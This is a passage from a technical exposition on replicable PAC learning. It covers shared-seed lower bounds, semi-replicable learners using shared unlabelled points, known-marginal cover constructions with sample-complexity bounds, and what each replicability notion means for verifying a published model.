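Even this weak agreement requires a shared seed. Suppose the class shatters two equally likely points, and each point's label is the flip of its own biased coin. Each pair of biases is a position in a square. For each of the four possible pairs of labels, consider the region where a learner without a shared seed returns that pair with probability at least 10%. These regions cover the square. On the left edge the first coin always gives 0, so the learner must usually label the first point 0, and on the right edge it must usually label it 1. The same holds for the second point on the bottom and top edges.

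A theorem from topology then implies that two regions with opposite labels at both points, such as those of 00 and 11, must meet. For the biases where they meet, two runs disagree at both points with probability at least 2%. The learner therefore cannot guarantee, with 99% probability, that two runs agree on even half of the distribution.

### Shared unlabelled points

Two runs that must return the same classifier need some shared information about the marginal. For thresholds on the real line, the difficulty was agreeing on a grid that suits an unknown marginal, and a shared set of unlabelled points can provide one. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* calls a learner ρ-semi-replicable if two runs with the same seed, the same unlabelled points and independent labelled samples return the same classifier with probability at least 1 − ρ.

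Suppose, for example, that some threshold fits all the labels and that no single point has positive probability. The two runs share 1,000 unlabelled points:

1. Sort the shared points and keep every 50th, starting from a random place that the shared seed determines.
2. Find the smallest example with label 1 among 2,000 labelled examples.
3. Return the next kept point at or above it as the cut, or the all-0 function if there is none.

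About 5% of the distribution lies between neighbouring kept points, so the error is below 0.1 with probability well above 99%. The smallest positive examples of two runs are on average at most 1/2,000 of the distribution apart, so the average number of shared points between them is at most one half. Only one shared point in 50 is kept, so the runs return different cuts with probability at most 1%.

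For a general class, both runs use the shared points to build a finite list of classifiers instead of a grid. They label the points in every way the class allows and apply the same ordinary learner for realizable data to each labelling. One labelling matches the best hypothesis in the class. If there are on the order of (v + log(1/β))/α shared points, the learner usually turns this labelling into a classifier within α/2 of that hypothesis, so the list contains a nearly optimal classifier.

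Unlike in the agnostic reduction of Bun and colleagues, where each run labels its own points, both runs now have exactly the same list, and a replicable learner for finite classes can choose from it. The number of labellings is at most about (v/α)^O(v), so its logarithm is of order v, up to logarithmic factors. Since the learner's sample size grows with the square of this logarithm, it needs

Õ( v²/(α²ρ²) )

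labelled examples.

No semi-replicable learner can use substantially fewer labelled examples for any class of VC dimension v, even with unlimited unlabelled points. The proof again uses biased coins at v shattered points, but now the runs must agree on all of them. A fully replicable learner is a semi-replicable one that ignores the shared points, so the bound also applies to it. This closes the 1/α gap, up to logarithmic factors, in the agnostic bounds for the class of all functions on v points.

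The shared points are also necessary. If d is infinite, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/α of them. This is because a distribution can put nearly all of its probability on one easy point and spread the rest, a small multiple of α, over a hard threshold problem. A shared sample much smaller than 1/α then usually contains no point from the hard part, so the two runs would have to solve that part without common information, which is impossible. For some classes, made up of v thresholds on separate axes, the minimum rises to about v/α. Both bounds hold even if the shared points are labeled.

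### A known marginal

A learner that knows the marginal can prepare its list before it sees any data. For thresholds with a continuous marginal, it can space the lines of a randomly shifted grid by probability instead of length. If the spacing is α and each run uses n examples, two runs end up in different cells with probability at most 1/(αn). For α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, 1,000 examples are enough.

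In general, the list is a finite cover of the class, which is a set of hypotheses such that every member of the class almost always agrees with at least one of them. Zhang uses a cover in which the probability of disagreement is at most α/256. This cover needs at most (2048e/α)^(2v) hypotheses, however large the class is.

Applying the earlier control-variate learner, which needs about (log M)^(3/2)/(αρ) examples for fixed β, directly to the cover would give (v·log(1/α))^(3/2)/(αρ). Zhang improves the power of the logarithm by choosing the reference hypothesis g more carefully:

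1. On one part of the data, train a one-inclusion predictor, a classical method whose average error after N examples is at most about v/N.
2. On another part, find the hypothesis in the cover with the fewest training errors.
3. Use fresh examples to choose the better of these two as g. The one-inclusion predictor keeps the average error low, and the hypothesis from the cover makes a large error unlikely.
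4. On the remaining data, estimate how the errors of the hypotheses in the cover differ from that of g, and draw one near g with exponential weights.

Only examples that g mislabels affect the estimates in step 4. With an error of about v/N, there are about v of them, so the estimates fluctuate by about √v/N. The exponential weights multiply this fluctuation by about v·log(1/α)/α, the logarithm of the cover's size divided by α. The result is below ρ when N is of order v^(3/2)·log(1/α)/(αρ). With the cost of confidence, the sample size is

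n = O( v^(3/2)·log(1/α)/(αρ) + log(1/β)/α )

for every finite class, whatever its size. For fixed α, no bound with a smaller power of v or 1/ρ can hold for all classes.

With v = 10, α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and ρ = 0.01, Zhang's explicit formula gives about 2.9 billion examples. The bound in terms of log M is lower until M reaches about 2⁷²⁰, so the new bound's advantage is mainly theoretical for classes of moderate size.

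The power 3/2 depends on noiseless labels. With noisy labels, the lower bound is about v²/(α²ρ²). Its proof uses a uniform distribution on v points, so the bound holds even if the learner knows the marginal. Running a replicable learner for finite classes on a cover of the class achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, even when the original class is infinite.

### Why a common cover removes d

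A list of q classifiers has Littlestone dimension at most log₂ q. For the lists above, log₂ q is of order v, up to logarithmic factors in v and 1/α. The two runs therefore replace a class whose Littlestone dimension may be infinite with a list whose Littlestone dimension is not much larger than v.

This works only if both runs use the same list. Any sample of moderate size is enough to construct a good cover, but two independent samples produce different covers. The list also cannot be fixed in advance without knowing the marginal, for the same reason that no fixed grid works for every distribution.

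Pointwise and approximate agreement require only that the votes at individual points are stable, not that there is a common list. The number of learners needed for this stability does not depend on the class. The dimension v affects the number of examples that each learner uses.

The table compares the rates, omitting logarithmic factors and the dependence on the confidence parameter. The first row assumes a countable domain. The third row also omits the terms that do not depend on v.

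| Demand on two runs | Labels | Governing dimension | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical classifiers, unknown marginal | realizable | d | at most d²/(α²ρ²) |
| Same label at each fixed point, countable domain | agnostic | v | v/(α²ρ²) |
| Same labels on all but a fraction γ | agnostic | v | v/(α²γ²) |
| Identical classifiers, about v/α shared unlabelled points | agnostic | v | v²/(α²ρ²) |
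| Identical classifiers, known marginal | realizable | v | v^(3/2)/(αρ) |

### Checking a published model

Under full replicability, a second team can rerun a published analysis with the same seed and its own data, then compare its classifier directly with the published one.

With pointwise replicability, two correct runs will often return different classifiers, so the team has to compare predictions on inputs that it chose beforehand. For ρ = 0.01, the predictions will differ on at most 100 of 10,000 inputs on average. These differences may occur together, because the same samples and seed affect all the predictions. Anyone who sees both classifiers first can easily find an input on which they disagree, such as a point between the two cuts. The guarantee is most useful to a person who asks whether one particular prediction would stay the same after retraining.

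Under approximate replicability, the second team can use fresh unlabelled data to estimate the share of inputs on which the two runs disagree, and compare it with γ. But the definition doesn't guarantee that they agree on any particular input. If a group makes up less than a fraction γ of the population, the predictions for its members could change in every run.

An exact comparison is possible again if the second team reuses the first team's unlabelled points. But if the published classifier depends on an unusual selection of those points, the second run will reproduce the classifier without revealing that dependence.

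When the marginal is known, the teams do not need to share data, but both rely on the same description of the population. If that description is wrong, the guarantees of accuracy and agreement no longer hold.
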